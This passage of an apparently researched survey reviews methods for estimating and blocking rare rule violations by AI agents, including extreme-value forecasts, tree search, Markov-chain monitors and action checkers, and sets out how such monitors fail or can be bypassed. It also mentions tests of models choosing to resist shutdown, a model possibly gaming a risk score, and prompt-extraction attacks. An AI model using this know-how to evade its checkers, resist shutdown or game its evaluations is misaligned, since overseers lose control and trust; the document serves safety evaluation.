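| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the result for 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts using the bell curve.

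In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When the worst tested query had a probability below 50% but the worst future query had one above 50%, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time. The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts to test whether it would choose options such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts from the bell curve. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

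Sampling hundreds of responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, and importance sampling can reduce the amount needed. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the risk of 7,725 reworded requests, then used 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated only to a group about 2.3 times as large as the first.

### When the forecast is too low

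The forecast assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same source, and that the test contains the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be worst. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when the second assumption fails, and divides the forecast error into three parts.

The first part of the error comes from chance and usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,001 score, but on the logarithmic scale of the fit, the top score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. The second part arises if the true tail curves away from a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The third part arises if the test misses a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, and it always lowers the forecast.

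In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contained text optimized to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line fitted to its results reflects only the ordinary prompts. If high scores on the ordinary prompts carry little information about the optimized ones, no other forecasting method could do better with the same data.

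An earlier version of the analysis, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), described overestimation as typical and as the safer kind of error. The current version adds evidence that underestimation also happens with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one case that they chose because the error was large.

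They propose training the model so that its worst scores do fall on the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments and lowered the worst-case risk. But a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this in one experiment and found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies.

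### Searching for the input or modelling the activations

Wu and Hilton tried two other approaches to rare prompts on very small models with one to four layers. The rare events were single output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, while Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs to obtain the true probabilities.

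One approach was importance sampling over inputs, which samples tokens that favour the rare output more often and then reweights the results. This gave the best estimates overall, but it needs to find at least one input that triggers the output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives an example where that is infeasible. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

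Their other approach doesn't need such an input. It splits the model's final activations from each of n runs into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which yields n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate rare probabilities because they are not really independent. They also found that searches over inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs.

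The researchers' own method breaks the rare event into stages, so that a probability of one in a million might become six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. It had lower bias than an older method that splits and recombines activations. But when they penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A company worried about catastrophic violations might reasonably prefer the older method for that reason.

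### Guarantees and access

| Method | Target | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | Rare outputs | Estimate, correct on average | Token probabilities of both versions; usually the weights, to build the unsafe one |
| Weighted ensemble | Rare outputs | Estimate, correct on average | Ability to pause, copy and continue runs; activations for the best results |
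| Logit path extrapolation | Rare outputs | Estimate that depends on a straight line | Token scores of the model and a less safe copy |
| Extreme-value forecast | Rare prompts | Estimate that depends on the shape of the tail | Token probabilities, or many samples per prompt |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Rare prompts | Estimate, correct on average, but often zero | Weights and the exact probability of each input |
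| Modelling activations | Rare prompts | Estimate that depends on assumptions about activations | Activations |

Outside testers of a commercial model often don't have access to its weights or token probabilities. They can still use the extreme-value forecast by sampling repeatedly, but this takes many samples per prompt. The developer can use any of these methods. Most of the evidence comes from short text responses by small models, and none comes from agents that use tools over hundreds of steps. For such an agent, a weighted ensemble would also have to copy the database and files each time it copied an unfinished run.

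No method in the table gives a guaranteed upper limit on the violation probability. If an unsafe version of the agent never takes some route to a violation, testers can't use its runs to put an upper limit on how often the real agent takes that route. They could add ordinary runs of the real agent, but only those runs would provide evidence about that route, and the rule of three would still apply to them.

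An estimate that is correct on average gives a lower limit on the true probability, p. Because the estimate can't be negative, the chance that it reaches 20 times p is at most 1 in 20. If a test gives an estimate of 82 in a million, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at least 4 in a million, which is enough to show that the agent fails a limit of one in a million. A systematic search of the tree of runs can give lower limits that don't depend on chance.

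## Searching the tree of runs instead of sampling it

A search program expands the tree of runs one branch at a time instead of drawing whole runs at random. It reads the probability of each continuation from the model, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that already contain a violation. The total is a lower limit on the violation probability p. This limit holds with certainty, whereas one estimated from sampled runs holds with 95% confidence. An upper limit is much harder to get because it has to allow for every branch the program has not explored.

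### Limits from a small tree

Suppose the office agent has to clean up the duplicates of a customer whose record has an old removal flag. The first diagram of this task left out unlikely actions, so this one gives every choice an "other" branch. We also assume that an employee asked about the flagged record always says to keep it.

```
clean-up request
├─ search by e-mail address (80%)
│  ├─ finish the clean-up (99%) ........ no violation
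│  └─ other (1%) ....................... unexplored
├─ search by name (19%)
│  ├─ ask (70%)
│  │  ├─ keep the record (97%) ......... no violation
│  │  ├─ delete it anyway (2%) ......... VIOLATION
│  │  └─ other (1%) .................... unexplored
│  ├─ archive (24%) .................... no violation
│  ├─ delete (5%) ...................... VIOLATION
│  └─ other (1%) ....................... unexplored
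└─ other (1%) .......................... unexplored
```

The program expands the most probable unfinished branch each time.

| Branch expanded | Violating | Clean | Unexplored | Limits on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up request | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Search by e-mail | 0 | 79.20% | 20.80% | 0 to 20.80% |
| Search by name | 0.95% | 83.76% | 15.29% | 0.95% to 16.24% |
| Ask | 1.22% | 96.66% | 2.12% | 1.22% to 3.34% |

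The 1.22% is the sum of the probabilities of two paths, 0.19 × 0.05 and 0.19 × 0.70 × 0.02. No run can follow both paths, so the sum counts no run twice. Because the rule is a safety property, every continuation of either path is also a violation. Further search can therefore only raise the lower limit. The upper limit is what the probability of a violation would be if every unexplored branch led to one.

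The two violating paths have a combined probability above 1%, though each is individually at or below it, so the claim that p is at most 1% is false for this request. In probabilistic model checking, a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the claimed limit is called a counterexample. According to *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016), the "most indicative" counterexample has the fewest paths and, among those of that size, the highest total probability. Here it consists of the two deletions. If p were exactly 1.22%, testers would need nearly 6,000 sampled runs to have a 50% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that p is above 1%.

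A search also produces witness runs, which are concrete runs that contain a violation and have a known probability. An agent can word the same deletion in thousands of ways, so a long list of witness runs may be tedious to read. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) groups paths that are likely to give an engineer similar information.

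### The cost of an upper limit

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate both limits for a model's answer to a single prompt. Their program always expands the most probable unfinished branch. It stops when no unfinished branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when its budget runs out. They prove that no other order reaches the tolerance with fewer forward passes, each of which calculates the next-token probabilities once.

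Many improbable branches can have a large total probability. In one worked example, a model has to write a command that lists files, and commands that delete files or change permissions are violations. After eight forward passes, every unfinished branch was below 8%, but together they made up 33%. The violations already found made up 9%, so the total violation probability was between 9% and 42%. Counting a forbidden command as soon as its first word appears would raise the lower limit to 17% and save three forward passes.

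The unexplored probability shrinks slowly. The next table shows its average over 300 prompts that asked Qwen3-4B to continue C or C++ code. A violation here is a known insecure pattern.

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Unexplored probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 220 | 39.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,160 | 24.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,130 | 15.3% |

These answers were at most 32 tokens long. If the trend continued, which is a crude assumption, reducing the unexplored probability to 0.1% would take more than 200 billion forward passes per prompt. By contrast, sampling 2,995 answers of 32 tokens each takes about 96,000 forward passes and, if all of them are clean, supports an upper limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence. Testers who can accept a 5% chance of error should therefore get their upper limits from sampling.

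Search does better when the decoding settings remove most of the tree. At temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, the unexplored probability on the same task fell to 1.1% after about 300 forward passes. Under greedy decoding, it reached zero after about 27 passes.

Wadhwa and colleagues also compared their search with sampling on prompts designed to produce toxic text. The search proved that Gemma-3-12B had a violation probability above 10% on 281 of 300 prompts, while the sampling method proved this for only 52 and used more than three times as many forward passes. But their sampling method also had to give certainty, so it added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it drew. An ordinary statistical test doesn't require certainty. If two sampled answers out of two are toxic, we can already say with 99% confidence that the rate is above 10%. The comparison therefore shows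 that search is better for getting certainty, but not that it finds risky prompts with the least compute.

Longer answers make the upper limit even harder to establish. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure the average number of next tokens a model effectively chooses between. It was only 1.23 for a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model answering science and mathematics questions. A tree that branches this little still has about 750 effective paths after 32 tokens (1.23^32), 10^18 after 200 and 10^90 after 1,000. They also found that the number of plausible next tokens usually falls as a text gets longer but rises again after unexpected feedback from the environment. An agent gets such feedback whenever a tool returns something surprising.

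Each search covers only one prompt, so a claim about many prompts still needs sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled 300 prompts per task and calculated a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the share that were risky. In a test of whether models would reveal leaked e-mail addresses, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of the five models, at 95% confidence. Repeating the same search changed the verdict on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the server did not return exactly the same token probabilities each time.

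### Using internal features to find rare violations

Expanding the most probable branch first finds rare violations slowly, because a well-trained model's most probable answers are usually harmless. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's activations to decide where to search. Its algorithm has four steps.

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. Average the tested model's activations over each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction associated with harmful answers.
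2. Score each unfinished branch by how closely its activations point in that direction, multiplied by the branch's probability. Short branches get a bonus so that the search does not abandon them too early.
3. Expand the branch with the highest score into its K most probable next tokens. If an extension is already harmful, add its probability to the lower limit and stop expanding it.
4. After half the budget, take the most promising branches and extend each with the most probable token until it becomes harmful or reaches the maximum length.

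If the direction is a poor guide, it leads the search to harmless branches, which add nothing to the total, so it cannot make the lower limit too high. However, the published pseudocode for the fourth step does not remove a branch after counting it, so the program could select the same branch again and count it twice. Anyone implementing the method has to prevent this, or the total is no longer a guaranteed lower limit.

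In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B responded to a harmful request at temperature 0.8 with top-k 10, and the search and sampling could each generate about 1,000 tokens. The search showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 5.95 × 10^-7, or about 6 in 10 million. Sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% interval from 0 to 4.9%. That interval corresponds to about 73 answers, so most of them must have been very short. If the true probability were close to the search's lower limit, a tester would need to sample about 1.7 million answers, on average, to see a harmful one.

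This proves that a harmful answer is possible, but it gives little information about how likely one is. Together, the two results leave a range whose highest value is about 80,000 times the lowest. Lower limits also can't rank models or settings. For the same request, the lower limit was 4.25 × 10^-7 at temperature 1, slightly less than at 0.8, but the search may have found a smaller share of the harmful answers at temperature 1, so the model wasn't necessarily safer at that setting.

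On some prompts, the search's lower limit was far too low to be useful. With Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 and top-k 20, 10% of the sampled answers to one request were harmful, with a sampling interval of 2.7% to 23.5%, but the search's lower limit was 5.7 × 10^-16. On another request, 2.5% of the sampled answers were harmful, and the search's lower limit was 8 × 10^-9.

The likely reason is that even a typical answer is improbable as an exact sequence of tokens. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, its probability is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. A search would have to add up about 250 million such answers to reach a total probability of 5%. Search therefore works well when a violation appears within a few tokens or follows from a common beginning, while sampling works better when violations are frequent but take many different forms.

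Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of this method on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, looking for prompts with a violation probability above 10%. For each combination of model and task, it identified 6 to 20 such prompts, compared with 8 to 47 for their own search on a similar budget. This test does not show which method is better at finding the much rarer violations that Nazeri and colleagues were looking for. In most of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words, so their limits strictly apply only to whether those words appear.

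### BOA, a search over an agent's runs

BOA is a search program first built for single answers. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a harmful answer whose probability was above a threshold. They point out that finding none does not prove that none exists, which is also true of a test with no failures.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, extend BOA to agents and argue that safety should be measured "by search, not sampling". They limit the search with a likelihood budget. A fixed minimum probability would exclude nearly all long runs, so their minimum depends on the length of the run:

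τ(n) = ε × L_n

Here L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens that the model generates in a sampled run, and the tester chooses ε. The safety score is the total probability of the safe runs at or above this minimum, divided by the total probability of all runs at or above it. A score of 1 means that every run at or above the minimum is safe.

BOA searches two kinds of tree. Within one model turn, a branch grows four tokens at a time, with up to ten alternatives at each point. The search first covers many different beginnings, then favours the branches the judge scores as most dangerous. When a turn ends in a tool call, the environment executes it, and the result becomes the start of a new tree for the next turn. If time runs out before a branch is finished, BOA samples several continuations and averages the judge's scores. Each point's score is the average of its branches' scores,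 weighted by their probabilities.

The prompts and the judge came from *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,000 test cases in eight risk categories, such as leaking data or losing property. Lin and colleagues ran four models on these cases with greedy decoding, then chose some cases where all four were safe, some where all four were unsafe and some where the results differed. Each search could take at most 600 seconds.

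| Model | Tokens per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 |

Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average safety score, 0.53, followed by Llama-3.1 70B with 0.52. On the prompts where all four models were safe under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1 70B averaged 0.88, whereas a test with one greedy run per prompt would have given it a perfect score.

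### How much BOA's scores show

The 0.88 is good evidence against relying on a single greedy run, but Lin and colleagues did not compare BOA with repeated sampling using the same amount of compute. They report that, for most of the models, a search takes about as much compute as 10 to 20 ordinary samples per prompt. If an agent violates its rule in 12% of runs on a prompt, the chance of seeing at least one violation is 72% with ten samples and 92% with twenty. Sampling might therefore have found many of the same problems.

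The likelihood budget can also exclude common violations. Suppose an agent refuses a request in exactly the same words half the time, and otherwise deletes a record, using one of a million equally likely wordings of the same length as the refusal. The average probability L_n is then about 25%, because half of the runs have a probability of 50% and the rest have almost none. With ε = 0.001, the minimum is 1 in 4,000. Each deletion run has a probability of only 1 in 2 million, which is below the minimum, so the safety score is by definition 1 even though the agent deletes a record in half of its runs.

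This example is extreme, but real models may resemble it. In their earlier paper, Lin and colleagues observed that safety-trained models often concentrate their refusals in the most probable answers. Sampling continuations of unfinished branches may catch some of the violations that the search misses, but it brings back the sampling error that the search was supposed to avoid.

The description of the score is inconsistent too. The definition weights each run by its probability, but the experimental section describes the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. The two values can differ widely because the search deliberately looks for unsafe runs. If it finds one safe run with probability 90% and nine unsafe runs with a total probability of 1%, the weighted score is 0.99 and the fraction is 0.10.

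The number of prompts is also inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report 72, but they describe choosing two "all safe" prompts, one "all unsafe" prompt and three mixed ones from each of eight categories, which makes 48. If that description is right, the 0.88 is an average over the 16 "all safe" prompts. Llama-3.1 70B could have scored 0.88 by being completely safe on fourteen of them and completely unsafe on two, or by being slightly unsafe on all sixteen.

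Errors by the judge may account for some of the missing 0.12. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human labels on 8.5% of 200 runs by another model. They had trained it on complete interactions, but BOA's sampled continuations were only 100 tokens long and may have ended before the agent did anything. BOA also counts every malformed tool call as safe, which may cause an error in the other direction.

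It is also unclear how much of the tree BOA searched for Llama-3.1 70B. BOA scores each point in the tree by sampling five continuations of 100 tokens each, or 500 tokens in total. The 1,100 tokens per prompt would be enough to score only about two points, unless many continuations ended early or the count excludes them.

BOA could also set a lower limit on p by adding up the exact probabilities of the unsafe runs it found, provided the judge labelled them correctly. The limit would apply only if the tools always gave the same responses, because BOA treats the environment as deterministic. For the office agent, it would not cover a day when an overnight job had cleared the old flags.

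These searches need the model's token probabilities, as do most of the methods for estimating rare violations. Nazeri and colleagues' method also needs the model's activations. The experiments used open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well search works on the strongest current agents.

### Sampling most of the run and searching the decision

Testers can also sample the long, varied part of a run and search only the short part where a violation may occur. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each prompt and searched the possible answers that followed each one. For one model, 164 chains contained code that looked secure, but 80 of them had more than a 10% chance of leading to an insecure answer. In the cases they inspected, the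 code in the reasoning stopped just before the line that caused the problem, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the risk.

The same idea could make tests of the office agent more precise. In the original tree, about 100 of 1,000 sampled clean-ups reach a record with an old flag, and about five end in an unconfirmed deletion. An estimate based on five deletions has a standard error of about 45%. If testers read the 5% probability of "delete" directly from the model each time it reaches a flagged record, the standard error falls to about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about 22,000 clean-ups for the same precision. The result is no longer a guaranteed limit but an estimate, and it misses any deletion that happens where the testers did not look.

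## Model checking an agent and blocking violations as it runs

Testing and tree search give a figure for the risk of a violation before anyone uses the agent. During a run, an operator can still prevent a violation and knows more, for example that the office agent has just found a record with an old removal flag. Some systems compute the risk from the agent's current state and intervene when it is too high. Others use a checker between the agent and its tools to refuse forbidden actions. Refusing actions removes branches from the tree of runs, so it can make a rule hold on every possible run, which a risk estimate can't do.

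### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

An agent's full state, including all its text and database contents, is far too large for a model checker. *ProbGuard* therefore describes each state by a few yes-or-no statements, called predicates. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates are enough: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. These give eight combinations, and an expert removes any that make no sense.

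The expert also marks the unsafe combination, which gives the CTL rule AG ¬unsafe. The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. Record some runs and translate every step into a combination of predicates.
2. Count the moves between combinations and turn the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on next with probability 31/184, or about 17%.
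3. At each step of a new run, find the current combination and compute the PCTL query P=?[G ¬unsafe], the chance of staying safe from here on.
4. If this chance is below a threshold θ, intervene.

Before calculating the probabilities, ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. Otherwise the chain would treat any move missing from the recordings as impossible. But this addition can greatly overstate small probabilities. Suppose the office agent reaches a flagged record 30 times in the recordings, never deletes it without confirmation, and has three possible next moves. The chain then gives an unconfirmed deletion a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, even if the agent actually makes this mistake once in a million times.

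The addition also makes AG ¬unsafe false in the learned chain wherever moves the expert considers possible can lead to an unsafe state. The CTL rule therefore defines what counts as unsafe, and the monitor acts on the probability.

Rules with deadlines need a countdown as part of the state. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. If the countdown runs out, the chain enters a violation state, so the deadline can be written as AG ¬violation.

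ProbGuard can respond to a high risk by stopping the run or by warning the agent. In the stove example, the chance of staying safe falls to 0.86, below a threshold of 0.9. ProbGuard then adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky move, but the agent can ignore it.

### ProbGuard's driving and household results

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They test whether the method can predict violations, but not how it performs with a language-model agent. The table gives the average time in seconds between the first warning and the violation in seven scenarios.

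| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, scenario 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, scenario 3 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario 1 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, scenario 2 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

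The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe drive, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would do at least as well. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and still warned before every violation, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o mini at temperature 0. The last column of the next table, calculated from the published rates, shows violations relative to the work done.

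| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe per 100 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 68 |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 60 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 26 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 25 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 29 |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all violations, but it completed only about one task in ten. Warning it at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and let it complete more than four times as many tasks, with almost as few violations per completed task. The warned agent completed 47.74% of tasks, which is 80.4% of its rate without monitoring, but Dantas and colleagues write that the completion rate itself stayed at 80.4%.

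### How many recorded runs the chain needs

Each chain in these tests came from only 30 recorded runs. The ProbGuard paper calculates that guaranteeing a computed probability within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence, would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for the single property that the monitor checks. An error of 0.1 is acceptable when 40% of runs are unsafe, but it is far too large for checking a limit of 1 in 1,000.

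A stronger guarantee, covering all CTL properties of the chain at once, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, ProbGuard calls the required sample "impractically large". A car stays in the same combination of predicates on more than 99.9% of steps, and some moves between combinations have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. A tiny error in one of these probabilities can greatly change the long-run result. The formula squares a measure of this sensitivity, which was between 10 million and 100 million, so each state would need over 10^14 times as many visits as without that factor. ProbGuard therefore used plain counts for driving, without the added ones, and accepted the weaker guarantee.

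Both guarantees cover errors from having too few runs, but not errors from a poor choice of predicates. If the robot tends to forget the stove after a second request, and no predicate records the number of requests, more recordings will not correct the estimate.

ProbGuard's chain also stays fixed once the agent is in use. AgentGuard, which Dantas and colleagues describe briefly, instead learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and uses it to check probabilities. Such a model can follow changes in the agent's behaviour, but it starts with little data and needs many runs to estimate how often a rare violation occurs.

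### Exact checking of an agent without memory

A model checker can compute the violation probability exactly if the environment's rules are known and the model has no memory. Gross and colleagues evaluated models this way on the grid of slippery ice, so their results have no sampling error.

Four of the five small models tested had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for an agent trained by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of exactly zero, which no number of clean test runs could have proved. But Mistral's moves kept it within four squares, so it could not reach the goal.

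The method relies on the model always giving the same answer at the same square. If the model has memory, its answer may also depend on how the agent got there, and the checker then needs a separate state for every history. Each move on the ice has up to three outcomes, so 20 moves on a grid of 16 squares allow up to 3.5 billion histories. An office agent's history also includes everything its users and tools have written.

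Checking is slow even when the agent has no memory. Checking DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before each move, took more than four hours on the 17 states of the ice task and hit the five-hour limit on a small stock-market simulation. The results also hold only for one random seed, because Gross and colleagues could not get the model's token probabilities from their software.

A developer could make an agent memoryless by giving it only a short summary at each step, such as whether an employee has confirmed the deletion. The checker would then have few states to cover, but the agent would lose everything in the conversation that the summary left out.

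Some agents follow a fixed workflow, which a program can check without running the model. AgentProof, one of the systems in Dantas and colleagues' review, converts such workflows into graphs and looks for paths that break a rule. It found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule requiring human approval. Checking graphs with up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. This kind of check covers the order of the steps, but not what the model writes or does within a step.

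### Refusing forbidden actions

The permission check on the office agent's delete command doesn't need a model of the agent. If every command passes through a check like this, AG ¬bad can be proved in three steps.

1. At the start of a run, the agent has not deleted anything, so it has not broken the rule.
2. Suppose it has not broken the rule before some command. If the command would break it, the program refuses and the database stays as it is. If not, the command runs and the rule still holds.
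3. The rule therefore holds after every command of every run, whatever tokens the model produces.

This argument depends on three conditions:

- **The checker sees every action.** Besides the other commands that can remove a record, it must cover any script that the agent schedules to run after it has finished.
- **It decides correctly.** The confirmation must refer to the right record, and it must still be valid when the deletion goes through.
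- **Nothing can bypass it.** Besides keeping the agent from editing the log, the operator must make sure that a command fails if the checker crashes or times out.

Blocking a deletion works because leaving a record alone doesn't break the rule. But when a car is about to hit something, doing nothing won't prevent the collision. The checker would have to block the car from accelerating several seconds earlier, which requires predicting what will happen, so ProbGuard tries to estimate the risk in advance.

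A checker that sometimes makes mistakes makes violations less likely but not impossible. Suppose it wrongly approves 10% of unconfirmed deletions. If its errors are independent and the agent attempts ten such deletions, there is about a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

Exact rules can also miss violations if they are incomplete. AgentSpec, another system in Dantas and colleagues' review, applies hand-written rules within milliseconds. It stopped all hazardous actions by household agents but only a little over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, probably because code can cause the same harm in many ways and whoever writes a rule has to think of each one.

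### ShieldAgent, a checker built on language models

Checking many policies is harder than checking a log entry. A program can't easily tell whether a message reveals private information or whether a user agreed to a purchase. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses language models to make these decisions. The system works in five steps.

1. GPT-4o reads policy documents, such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act, and writes LTL rules. Further prompts make vague rules more precise and merge duplicates, and experts can correct the result.
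2. Training on actions labelled safe or unsafe gives each rule a weight.
3. When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action.
4. Language models and other tools decide whether each statement in those rules is true. A program then checks the rules.
5. The system compares the total weight of the rules satisfied if the agent acts with the total if it does not. It allows the action if acting scores well enough in comparison.

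Chen and colleagues use weights because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms. But weights also let the system allow an action that breaks a correct rule. Suppose "delete only after confirmation" has weight 1 and "carry out requested clean-ups" has weight 2. ShieldAgent's formula then gives an unconfirmed deletion during a clean-up a probability of e²/(e² + e), or 73%, and not deleting 27%. The deletion goes ahead unless the operator requires a larger margin.

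In a test on about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. It also checked an agent's actions step by step on six websites and gave the agent feedback. Without a checker, 23% to 68% of successful tasks complied with the policies, depending on the website. With ShieldAgent, 51% to 81% did, so about one successful task in five still broke a policy even on the website with the highest compliance.

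ShieldAgent can check every action if the operator sends each one through it, although it may miss some of what a click on a web page sets off. Its logical check is exact, but language models supply the rules and facts for that check, so it sometimes decides wrongly. If a model samples its answer at temperature 1, a wrong answer always has some probability, for the same reason that the agent itself could commit almost any violation.

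Whether an agent can bypass ShieldAgent depends on how the operator installs it. If ShieldAgent only gives feedback, as in the website test, the agent can ignore it. ShieldAgent also reads the same web pages as the agent, so text planted there by an attacker might mislead both. The attacks in Chen and colleagues' benchmark targeted only the agent. An operator can therefore use ShieldAgent to reduce violations of policies that no simple program can check, but can't claim that it makes violations impossible.

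### When the formal rule is wrong

A checker can apply a rule perfectly and still allow harm if the rule doesn't mean what its author intended. For example, a language model might translate the office rule as "no deletion before a confirmation" and leave out that the confirmation must be for the same record. The formula would be valid and pass most ordinary runs, but after one confirmation the agent could delete every record in the database.

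Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for this reason. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were correct on one benchmark. The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program could read 96.1% of the translations, and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Dantas and colleagues say the higher figure is for the best model that had extra training on the task.

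Zuo and colleagues found the wrong translations by turning each translation and a correct version into graphs and testing whether the graphs had the same structure. If they had checked only whether a planner could solve the problem, they would have accepted most of the errors.

These figures are weak evidence of how well current models write safety rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the benchmark covers three toy domains, such as stacking blocks. The benchmark's translations also describe a starting situation and a goal, not a prohibition. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better in SENTINEL's test, which is closer to the task here, but it still got nearly a quarter of the safety rules wrong. So someone who understands both the policy and the logic has to read every formula.

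### The cost of blocking

Refusing a forbidden action doesn't complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Across 2,970 runs, they compared an agent without a checker, one with a general checker and one whose checker also had the company's policy. Dantas and colleagues report that, in this study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

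The checker may not have blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Sah and colleagues describe the figure that way in their abstract, but in the introduction they write that the checker intercepted non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, meaning runs. The only related measure they define is the share of runs with at least one intervention. If the 94% refers to this measure, it doesn't show what share of unsafe actions the checker stopped.

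The checker also didn't fully block the agent. After a rejection, the agent could revise its action, with up to three attempts per turn. If the checker rejected all three, the system carried out the last one anyway. The same model proposed the actions and checked them, so it could make the same mistake in both roles. The study therefore provides little evidence about a strict checker that works independently of the model.

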